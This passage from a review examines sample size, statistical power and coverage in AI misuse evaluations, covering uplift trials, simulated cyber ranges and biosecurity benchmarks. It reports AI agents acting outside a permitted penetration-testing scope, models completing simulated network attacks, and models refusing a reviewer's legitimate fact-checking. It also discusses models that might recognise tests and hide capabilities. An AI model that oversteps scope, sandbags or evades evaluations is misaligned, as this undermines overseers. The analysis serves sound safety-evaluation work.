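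The retest used newer models and had them act for themselves instead of advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed. To find out, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give novices the 2026 models as chatbots. If the older models also succeeded as agents, the original trial would have missed a danger that already existed when it was run, because it tested the models only as advisers.

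A novice who cannot use a chatbot's advice limits what the model can achieve. With an agent, that limit may disappear, and a trial with novices would then mostly measure how often they hinder the agent. In future trials, it would be sensible to run the agent alone first and test it with people only if it fails.

One of the models also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. This suggests that an incompletely repaired system may be easier to attack the second time. Because the second run was not independent of the first, its time and cost understate what the model would have needed on a fresh target. Evaluators can avoid this problem by resetting the target before every run.

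### How long the null result lasted

The last participants finished in January 2026, Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Sperisen and colleagues describe their retest as showing what AI could do by April. When RAND published the original trial on 28 May, its null result was still valid for chatbots from 2025 but already out of date as a guide to what attackers could do.

AISI's measurements suggest how quickly such results go out of date. AISI estimates how long a task, measured in human expert time, models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate was every eight months.

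If the doubling time is D, and the dangerous task is m times as long as the longest task that models can manage when the evaluators choose them, then a rough estimate of how long a null result will last is:

months of validity = D × log2(m)

| How much longer the dangerous task is | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months |
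| 10 times | 27 months | 15.6 months |

The margin starts shrinking when evaluators choose which models to test. RAND's trial used leading models from August 2025 and appeared about nine months later, so at the faster rate even a fourfold margin would have almost run out by publication. The formula assumes that progress is steady and that tasks differ only in length, and it doesn't account for models giving better advice to human users. It may also overestimate how long a margin lasts, because AISI found that newer models had exceeded its projections.

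A finding of danger lasts longer than a null result, because a newer model can usually do what an older one did unless its developer adds safeguards or somebody repairs the target. A null result should therefore come with an expiry date and a cheap check on whether it still holds. The original trial gave participants up to 1,256 working hours in total, which nobody could repeat every month. But RAND could rerun the challenges with each new agent for about the price of a meal, and treat the null result as void as soon as an agent succeeded.

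### Targets without defenders

RAND's targets contained weaknesses but did not respond to attacks. In many companies, software flags suspicious activity and security staff can disconnect a machine or block an account. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests that cover only attack also leave out the help AI gives defenders, and they recommend adding people who can detect and counter the attack. Adding defenders makes a test cost more, and the result then depends on how good they are.

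Defenders could make a large difference even if they rarely notice any single action. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of triggering a response that stops the attack, an agent that always succeeds against a passive target would succeed only about 19% of the time. At 10% per step, it would succeed about 3% of the time. Evaluators do not know the real probabilities, and a 3% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of companies.

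AISI's own test networks had the same gap. AISI says they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. AISI still said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

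AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest, a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*), so the five hours in Constantin's headline are not typical.

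This is much better evidence about defended targets than RAND's retest, but it does not settle the question. The network ran automated protection software on its machines, but it had no security team, and no human or AI responded to incidents. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach protected systems more easily than intended. The models' safeguards were also off. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result cannot replace an uplift trial. Zorz does report AISI's view that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

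Poorly defended targets are also common outside the laboratory. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker reportedly broke into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. A passive target may be a fairly realistic test of attacks on that kind of victim.

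### Forty penetration testers in matched pairs

A more recent experiment gave people an agent instead of a chatbot and found a large benefit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network.

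The AI group used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Yu and colleagues chose the model partly because it does not often refuse this work. They also ran the same agent once without a person.

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
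| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 experiments. Comparing each person with someone of similar experience made this small study more informative, but 20 pairs can still reliably detect only a large effect. For a two-sided test to be significant, the same group must score higher in at least 15 pairs. The study has an 80% chance of reaching that threshold only if the person with AI would score higher in about 80% of all such pairs.

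The scoring also avoided a floor effect, because participants earned points for every weakness they demonstrated and all 40 gained a foothold in the outer part of the network. Reaching the internal network was more comparable to completing one of RAND's chains. The gain on that measure was 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 if the pairing is ignored.

Experts checked each claimed finding before it counted, and they rejected about a quarter of the AI group's claims and a fifth of the other participants'. Counting unchecked claims would have slightly exaggerated the benefit of AI.

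The contrast with RAND's trial may not be due to the agent, because the participants, models, targets and scoring also differed. All but two of the 40 participants had at least established hands-on experience of penetration testing, whereas RAND had studied lower-skilled attackers.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together achieved what neither could easily achieve alone, because the agent by itself did not reach the internal network in its one run. One run is too little evidence for that. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get in, so an agent that was just as capable without a person would fail a single run about 35% of the time. Four failures in four runs would have been significant evidence that people helped. The AI cost about $7.50 per participant, so three more runs would probably have cost very little.

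The larger limitation is that the experiment used only one network. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal systems, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without AI used a different route, on which nobody in the AI group succeeded. If that application had been secure, AI's advantage might have shrunk or disappeared. As with Amazon's single scenario in each domain, adding networks would reveal more about AI's general effect than adding people.

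The AI group, using agents, also made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted scope, and four people accounted for 87% of them. The control group made eight. A criminal would not be bound by a permitted scope, but indiscriminate probing might alert a network's active defenders. If so, a test without defenders would overstate how useful the agent is.

### Which users benefit most

RAND's trial gave weak evidence that novices gained more than technical participants, but a much larger comparison suggests the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity training and competitions, analysed a three-day event in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

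Hack The Box says that 73.3% of the AI teams that attempted at least one challenge completed one, compared with 46% of human-only teams. With more than a thousand teams, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But teams in the competition weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have been more skilled or committed to begin with. RAND's trial of 157 people provides better evidence about the cause of any difference, but it is too small to settle which group benefits most.

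Technical skill may also be becoming the wrong way to divide participants. Anthropic analysed how attackers misuse its models and concluded that orchestration, meaning organising agents and tools to carry out an attack, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. A person with no security training who has spent months directing coding agents would count as a novice in most trials, but might do better than a trained technician who has only used a chatbot. Researchers planning a new trial could record both kinds of experience and match participants on them before assigning them to groups.

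## Automated test suites: how many tasks and runs, and what they cover

When an agent can carry out an attack alone, evaluators can test it hundreds of times without recruiting anyone. Sample size then depends on the number of tasks, runs per task, and configurations (combinations of model version, supporting software, computing budget and safeguards).

### Tasks and runs

A score can be wrong by chance for two reasons. Another set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a suite has T tasks with r runs each, the standard error of the average score is:

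standard error = √(B/T + W/(T × r))

B is the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs shrinks only the second term.

Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. Its true score is 50%, B is 0.20 and W is 0.05. The table shows the standard error for suites with this mix of tasks.

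| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Error for all tasks of this kind | Error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

Running the 100 tasks ten times barely improves the estimate of the model's general ability. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 results as independent would understate the error, reporting 1.6 points instead of 4.5. The last column applies to narrower questions, such as whether a model solves these particular tasks more often after an update.

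AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a method that accounts for variation across both tasks and runs. AISI estimated the length of task a model can complete, then calculated the estimate's margin of error by resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times and measuring the spread of the results. But resampling cannot make up for tasks the suite lacks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every run. With so few tasks, that result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with the model failing up to 39% of such tasks.

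Small differences between models are often within the margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. AISI's suite had 95 tasks across four difficulty tiers. Even if all 95 had been expert-level and the two models had disagreed on only a fifth of them, the 2.8-point gap would have a standard error of about 4.6 points with one run per task.

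### Configurations

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that they process) per task in this suite, but allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage. The limit keeps the scores comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that the scores understate what the models can do.

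Results can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. Digital Watch reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

An attacker will use whichever configuration works best, so evaluators should look for the best one instead of averaging them. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five equally good configurations have scores with independent standard errors of 5 points, the highest score will overstate the model's ability by about 6 points on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the configuration on one set of runs and measuring its performance on another.

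### Ten runs on one network

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. The two most reliable models had completed it 6 and 7 times.

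Ten runs are enough to distinguish Kimi K3 from those models. If Kimi K3 were as good as Mythos Preview, which had six successes, a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favor would occur about 3% of the time. Ten runs are too few to distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, which had three successes (p = 0.19).

One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. For misuse, though, the chance of succeeding at least once matters more than the average success rate. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

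GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which puts its success rate there at 78% or more at the 95% confidence level. Adding runs on the same network would not establish a bound for other networks. Constantin reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished. Excluding unfinished runs inflates the success rate if the model was struggling in them, but not if they stopped for technical reasons.

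Simulated networks are slow to build but inexpensive to run, so evaluators have reason to run a few networks many times. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, whereas 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open collection of simulated networks, which spreads the sample across several of them. It reports that models' results varied widely between runs and that models struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in.

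### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes a model never does the thing evaluators fear. If the true rate of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, which for rare events is approximately:

upper limit = 3/n

If no event occurs in 300 trials, the upper bound on its rate is 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an event, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

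In 41 tasks from the ExploitBench benchmark, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The rule gives an upper limit of about 7% for its success rate. But all 41 tasks involve flaws in the same component of the Chrome browser, so that limit does not apply to other software. CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because the score came from this benchmark alone. The wider interval is a sensible warning, but it cannot show how the model would do on untested kinds of attack.

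The trials must also be independent. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 templates, each reworded ten times, and answers to the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 prompts then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, which raises the limit from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of how tasks and runs become confused. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, and nobody outside the company can work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That share would be closer to what users experience.

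### Suites that measure harmful answers

Kaur also calculated the statistical power of eight widely used test suites, most of which measure how often models give harmful answers rather than their dual-use capability. A model that refuses every dangerous request would get a perfect score on such suites, whether it is highly capable or knows nothing about weapons.

Kaur assumed that one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, and asked how often each suite would detect the difference.

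| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect the difference | Upper limit if no answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,679 prompts per model, the same number as the formula for comparing two groups of people gives. The last column looks better because bounding one model's rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. AdvBench is too small to show reliably that an update halved a 1% rate, but a clean result on it would show that the rate is below 1%.

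The 1% rate is an assumption, and the suites also differ in what they test. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench has the highest statistical power, but it is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A result with no failures on either would be weak evidence of how often a model answers dangerous requests.

Kaur argues against using larger sets of fixed prompts to test for very rare harms. When deciding whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers can learn more. Suppose such a tester would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that matching this at a 0.1% rate would take about 4,400 fixed prompts.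 A campaign counts as one trial even if the tester sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply.

### CyberDualEval's single run

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) measures capability as well as refusals. It has 430 tasks based on known software flaws, each divided into three phases. The model first has to find and explain a flaw, then show that the flaw is real, and finally use it in a working attack. Each of the 1,290 phases starts afresh, so a model that refuses or fails one can still attempt the next.

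The researchers could check automatically whether a model had succeeded in only 401 phases, drawn from 257 tasks.

| Phase | In the full benchmark | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and explaining the flaw | 430 | 190 |
| Demonstrating the flaw | 430 | 125 |
| Working attack | 430 | 86 |

Saebo and colleagues chose this subset based on which phases they could check reliably, not at random. Three security experts had rated each task by how close a successful demonstration would bring an attacker to causing harm. Tasks with the highest rating make up 45% of the full benchmark but only 30% of the subset. Success rates in the subset may therefore differ from those in the full benchmark, and a larger subset chosen in the same way would not fix this.

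The researchers ran each of ten models once and published no error bars, giving the single run as the reason. But one run of each task is enough to estimate the error of an average score. That estimate combines variation between tasks with variation between runs. With only one run, the researchers could not separate the two, or estimate how often a model would succeed if an attacker tried several times.

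Error bars would have helped readers compare the three models with downloadable weights, which completed between 59.3% and 63.6% of the risky phases. The lowest and highest rates are consistent with 96 and 103 successes out of 162. Each has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, or more if results on phases of the same task are correlated, so the order of the three models could easily be due to chance.

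Five of the seven closed models completed no risky phases because they, or more often their providers' filters, refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw. Across all seven, filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of refusals. A score of zero here is evidence about safeguards, and the same model might do very well without them. Saebo and colleagues used each provider's default reasoning effort, which was medium for some models and the maximum for another.

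Dividing tasks into phases shows where a model fails, but it can hide how much earlier progress helps. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a working demonstration for each of the 27 most dangerous tasks in one experiment. It then produced 26 working attacks, compared with 15 without the demonstrations. Someone who already has part of an attack may therefore gain more from a model than its scores on unaided tasks suggest.

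### Which stages the tests cover

CyberDualEval covers finding and exploiting flaws. The Last Ones covers what an attacker does after gaining access, because AISI designed the network for attacks to start there. Neither covers choosing a real organisation to attack, tricking its staff, or turning access into money or damage. High scores on both tests would not show that a model can do everything in between, such as adapting an attack to a target whose software it has never seen.

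*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), which maps benchmarks to stages of an attack, describes The Last Ones as "unsaturated" and as covering the full attack chain. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. Calling the test unsaturated was still defensible in July, when the best models failed in at least 3 of 10 attempts. However, the test does not cover the full chain, because it begins after the break-in.

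The paper's map of biological tests is more useful. It divides the gains models provide into three layers.

| Layer | State of the evidence in July 2026 | What automated tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Large gains, tests saturated | Whether a user can apply the answer |
| Design on a computer | Substantial gains, tests not yet saturated | Whether the design works when somebody makes it |
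| A complete attack | Low and uncertain gains | Hands-on work, materials and release |

The paper concludes that better information may not matter much while physical work remains the hardest stage. This is true of the absolute success rate, but better information can still multiply the number of people who succeed.

A test can also include questions about a stage without covering the work it involves. The paper lists a model from 2025 that had saturated written questions about all five stages of a biological attack, but those questions could not test whether anyone could complete a stage in practice. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the field, focusing on the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the review's facts but gave up because nearly every model refused to work on the subject.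 Evaluators who leave safeguards on face the same problem when they try to measure a model's knowledge.

Coverage within a stage can also be uneven. LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, built 111 tests in which an agent works out a biological property from experimental data. The tests' coverage depends on what data scientists have published. Of the 56 tests on viruses, 20 concern coronaviruses, almost all of them the virus that causes COVID-19. A model could do well because so much has been written about that virus, and might give less help to an attacker interested in another one.

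*BioTIER* (2026) argues that existing biosecurity benchmarks are often small or narrow. Its benchmark covers a wider range of requests, from harmless to catastrophic, but tests whether models refuse them, so it does not fill the gaps in capability testing.

### When models beat the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists the 2025 model at about 41% and experts at 22%. Models could still improve on 41%, so the test was not saturated, but evaluators could no longer use it to rule out expert-level help with these problems.

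A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would need the tested skill. If so, a model that scores far below experts on a well-designed test probably lacks an important ability, provided evaluators tried seriously to elicit it. A model that beats the experts may still be unable to guide someone through an attack, because the test does not cover everything an attack requires. But its developer needs other evidence before it can claim the model is safe. OpenAI was in this position with Astra in August 2026.

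Many biological tests have reached this point. Epoch AI reviewed eight developers and found that the publicly described benchmarks in their latest reports had all saturated rapidly, including those on practical laboratory skills. SecureBio later assessed an unreleased model and reported scores above the previous best on its four question-and-answer tests. It still considered the practical consequences uncertain, and concluded that help for experts planning sophisticated attacks remained a critical concern.

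Easy questions also reduce the effective size of a benchmark. Item response theory is a method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In a simple version of it, if a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the information the question gives about the model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. A thousand questions that a model gets right 99% of the time therefore give about as much information about its ability as 40 questions that it gets right half the time.

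*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. It found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a harder group still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would understate those gains because scores on the easy ones had little room to rise, so developers could report results on the hard tasks separately.

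Benchmarks also overlap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 models. They could predict performance from 1–3% of the questions, or about 50 to 150. This is a good reason to shorten a suite that developers run often, but not to drop rare kinds of task from a misuse evaluation, because a new model might be unusually good at those.

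Tests that replace saturated ones are themselves becoming saturated sooner. In the July assessment, the best models achieved ExploitBench's most serious outcome on an average of 20 of its 41 tasks. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra had a perfect score by early September. AISI's chief executive said that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

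Some evaluators now use targets without a fixed answer key. The security company Irregular, for example, tests models on real software. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Such results are strong evidence of capability and are hard to explain by memorisation. Failures are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.

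*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI defenders that monitor the network and respond during the attack. This would cover a stage that most tests omit, and the test would get harder as the defenders improved. But an improved attacker could then score no higher than before, because the defenders had improved too. To measure progress, evaluators could also run every new attacker against an old defender.

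A model might fail a harder test for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a broken tool or an impossible task. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability, to show how often the test detects it. In Zero Energy, the Astra models unintentionally served as one. On their own, the failures that AISI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol could have meant that the network had no way in, but the Astra models' successes make those failures much better evidence that Sol lacked the ability.

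## Guidance, law and reporting standards on what counts as enough

Small, narrow tests are inadequate according to both official and academic guidance on these evaluations, but the guidance contains few numbers. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published some of the more specific guidance in February 2025.

### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues argue that a threshold is meaningful only if it is backed by a rigorous evaluation. They say evaluators should test enough scenarios to sample the important combinations of weapon material and attacker skill, use diverse methods and recruit "large enough participant sample sizes". Red teams should have versions of the model that do not refuse requests, and should try improvements an attacker could foreseeably make, such as adding software tools or training the model further on specialist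 material. Evaluators should also check whether the model can recognise a test and hide its capabilities.

The list gives no number of scenarios, methods or participants, but Raman and colleagues do propose limits on the size of the effect, which imply sample sizes. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage by at least 25 percentage points, or the rated accuracy or completeness of a plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale. For other measures, the limit is a gain of at least ten points that closes half the gap between non-experts and experts.

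If 10% of people succeed unaided and the model makes no difference, a trial needs roughly 18 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 25-point rise. If half succeed unaided, it needs about 50 per group. A trial much smaller than Active Site's could therefore meet the main standard. The 25-point limit is also lax for hard tasks, because a model could raise success from 1% to 20%, a twentyfold increase, and stay below it.

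Raman and colleagues say evaluators could compare the limit with either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. They add in a footnote that if the interval overlaps the limit, evaluators should do more work with a larger sample. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have cleared Claude Sonnet 4 on its planning trial alone, because the interval for the model's 17-point advantage extends past 25 points on any reading of the published error figures.

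Raman and colleagues want developers to act when uplift is "substantial", for example halfway to expert performance, instead of waiting until it is "severe". This margin of safety allows for uncertain risk estimates, incomplete elicitation and safeguards that attackers can remove. It matters most for models with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw. A margin is a sensible response to these problems because recruiting more people would not fix them. But in a small trial, chance error alone can be as large as the margin. With ten people per group and two successes in each, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 35 percentage points either way.

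Citing earlier work on risk thresholds, they also recommend stricter limits when evaluators have considered fewer scenarios and types of harm. A developer that tested one scenario per domain, as Amazon did, would have to set a lower limit on acceptable uplift than one that tested nine, though they give no formula for how much lower.

They also reject statistical significance as a definition of intolerable risk, because a sensitive study can detect effects too small to matter. A rule based on significance would penalise developers for running large trials.

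On hidden capability, Raman and colleagues tentatively propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An evaluator would need about 153 independent prompts for an 80% chance of distinguishing those two rates. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could evade this test by answering at random.

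### What researchers say goes wrong

The RAND-led interview study by Paskov and colleagues gives a better idea of why such recommendations are hard to follow. The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one worked for an AI company, so the study provides little evidence about developers' internal practice. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, seven concerned worst-case misuse and three were never expected to be published.

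From the interviews, Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges:

- covering only some of the routes to an outcome
- choosing a control group
- recruiting the right people
- allowing for differences in skill with AI
- keeping the model constant
- preventing contamination between groups
- separating the model's effect from participants' expectations of it
- documenting methods despite secrecy
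- applying results to other models and later dates

The list does not include statistical power because Paskov and colleagues left out the standard category for problems of statistical estimation, as people had reported other kinds of difficulties. This is surprising, given that the studies had a median of only 110 participants. Researchers may regard small samples as unavoidable, or they may worry more about errors that a larger sample would not correct.

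Incomplete coverage of routes is an error, but Paskov and colleagues consider it defensible if researchers state which routes they allowed and match the restriction to their question. Their interviewees suggested that organisations build shared libraries of tasks, so that no single team has to pay for broad coverage. Shared tasks would also make studies easier to compare, although a flaw in one would affect every study that used it. Domain experts could judge how well each task represents the real activity, and researchers could record before a trial what they would conclude from each possible result.

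The control group is harder to define than in a drug trial, because the model is added to a set of tools that already includes some AI. Some studies give their control groups basic internet search, while others provide human experts or different software. The same model will show less uplift against the better-equipped control groups. Interviewees wanted standard sets of control tools for common settings, and a clear statement of which earlier technology the model replaces.

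Raman and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons between a new model and existing ones, especially for models with downloadable weights. Three successive models could each add ten points to the success rate, staying under a 25-point limit each time but adding 30 points in total. One of the RAND study's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Paskov and colleagues rated only one of the nine challenges, changes to the model, as native to language models. A drug keeps the same formula throughout a trial, but a developer can alter a model, its filters or its tools without telling anyone. One interviewee, planning a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that what appeared to be the same model had begun refusing more requests. If AI raises success from 10% to 30% before an update but only from 10% to 15% after it, and half the participants use each version, the measured uplift will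 be about 12.5 points, which is not the effect of either version. Researchers could avoid this problem if developers guaranteed access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

Contamination is a more familiar problem, but it is unusually hard to prevent in AI trials because people in the control group can open a chatbot at home, whereas those in a drug trial can rarely obtain the drug. If one in five members of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, a true rise from 10% to 20% will look like a rise from 12% to 20%. Detecting it then requires about 256 people per group instead of about 155.

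Interviewees had tried or proposed monitoring, restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to breaking the rules. Bonuses for success make participants as motivated as a real attacker might be, but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Other proposals included training everyone in AI use, running pilots with AI agents and studying products that companies release to some customers before others. Staggered releases are an inexpensive source of evidence about programmers or customer service staff. Researchers would learn little about weapons this way, since they can't count the attacks that customers with early access attempt.

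Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with complementary designs. They do not say how many, or what a regulator should do when the studies disagree.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers can't combine studies that omit their sample sizes or methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, lists 28 items that a developer's report should include about each chemical or biological benchmark. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. An assessor gives each item one point, half a point or nothing. Six of the subjects it covers bear most directly on sample size and coverage.

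| Subject | Needed for partial credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Type of attacker, kind of misuse and AI capability | Why the test suits that threat, and its main limitations |
| Test size | Number of questions or tasks the model attempted | Size of the original test, and how evaluators chose any subset |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs |
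| Human comparison | Number of people and their qualifications | How evaluators recruited them, and likely biases |
| Meaning of a score | Whether it could show that a capability is present or absent | The scores that would do so, and when the developer chose them |
| Conclusion | What evidence would have changed it | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

None of these items sets a minimum. A developer could test 12 questions, compare the model with two experts and still receive full credit for reporting those numbers. The standard assesses the quality of reporting, and it warns that a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed.

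One of the standard's model answers gives a score of 47.3% from ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Elsewhere, the standard gives the spread of such scores as 8.2 points. With that spread, variation between runs alone would produce almost exactly this interval, so the interval doesn't account for the chance that different questions would have given a different score. On a test of 50 pass-or-fail questions, the choice of questions could add an error of up to 14 points either way. A future version of the standard could ask developers to state which sources of error their intervals include.

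The checklist also includes how long staff had to consider the results before release, because some past evaluators had only days. It does not fully cover human trials, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on them. The appendix recommends that researchers state what their study has enough statistical power to show, describe how they recruited participants and explain their choice of task. It also recommends disclosing whether the study followed a whole threat chain or examined a few steps closely, because neither approach is always best. For more detailed rules, it refers researchers to medical standards such as CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials.

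Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they invited the companies to dispute the scores. Of the 23 items they counted, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were satisfied only partly, and seven were not satisfied by any report. Those seven included example questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

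Individual evaluations met fewer items than those totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable items, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 11 of 20 for o3. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google reported confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers therefore couldn't tell from any of the reports whether a gap between the model and the experts was larger than chance would produce.

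Small changes in a test can also alter the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose a single answer. When SecureBio required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been too saturated to show o3's improvement.

All three reports predate the standard, so they show what developers disclosed without it. They were among the most detailed available at the time.

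Secrecy limits what developers can report publicly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) puts participant profiles, main findings and study limitations in the public tier. Fully specified threat models and detailed results go only to trusted networks. That may be prudent, but outsiders can't judge scenario coverage without knowing which scenarios a developer tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* partly addresses this by letting a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

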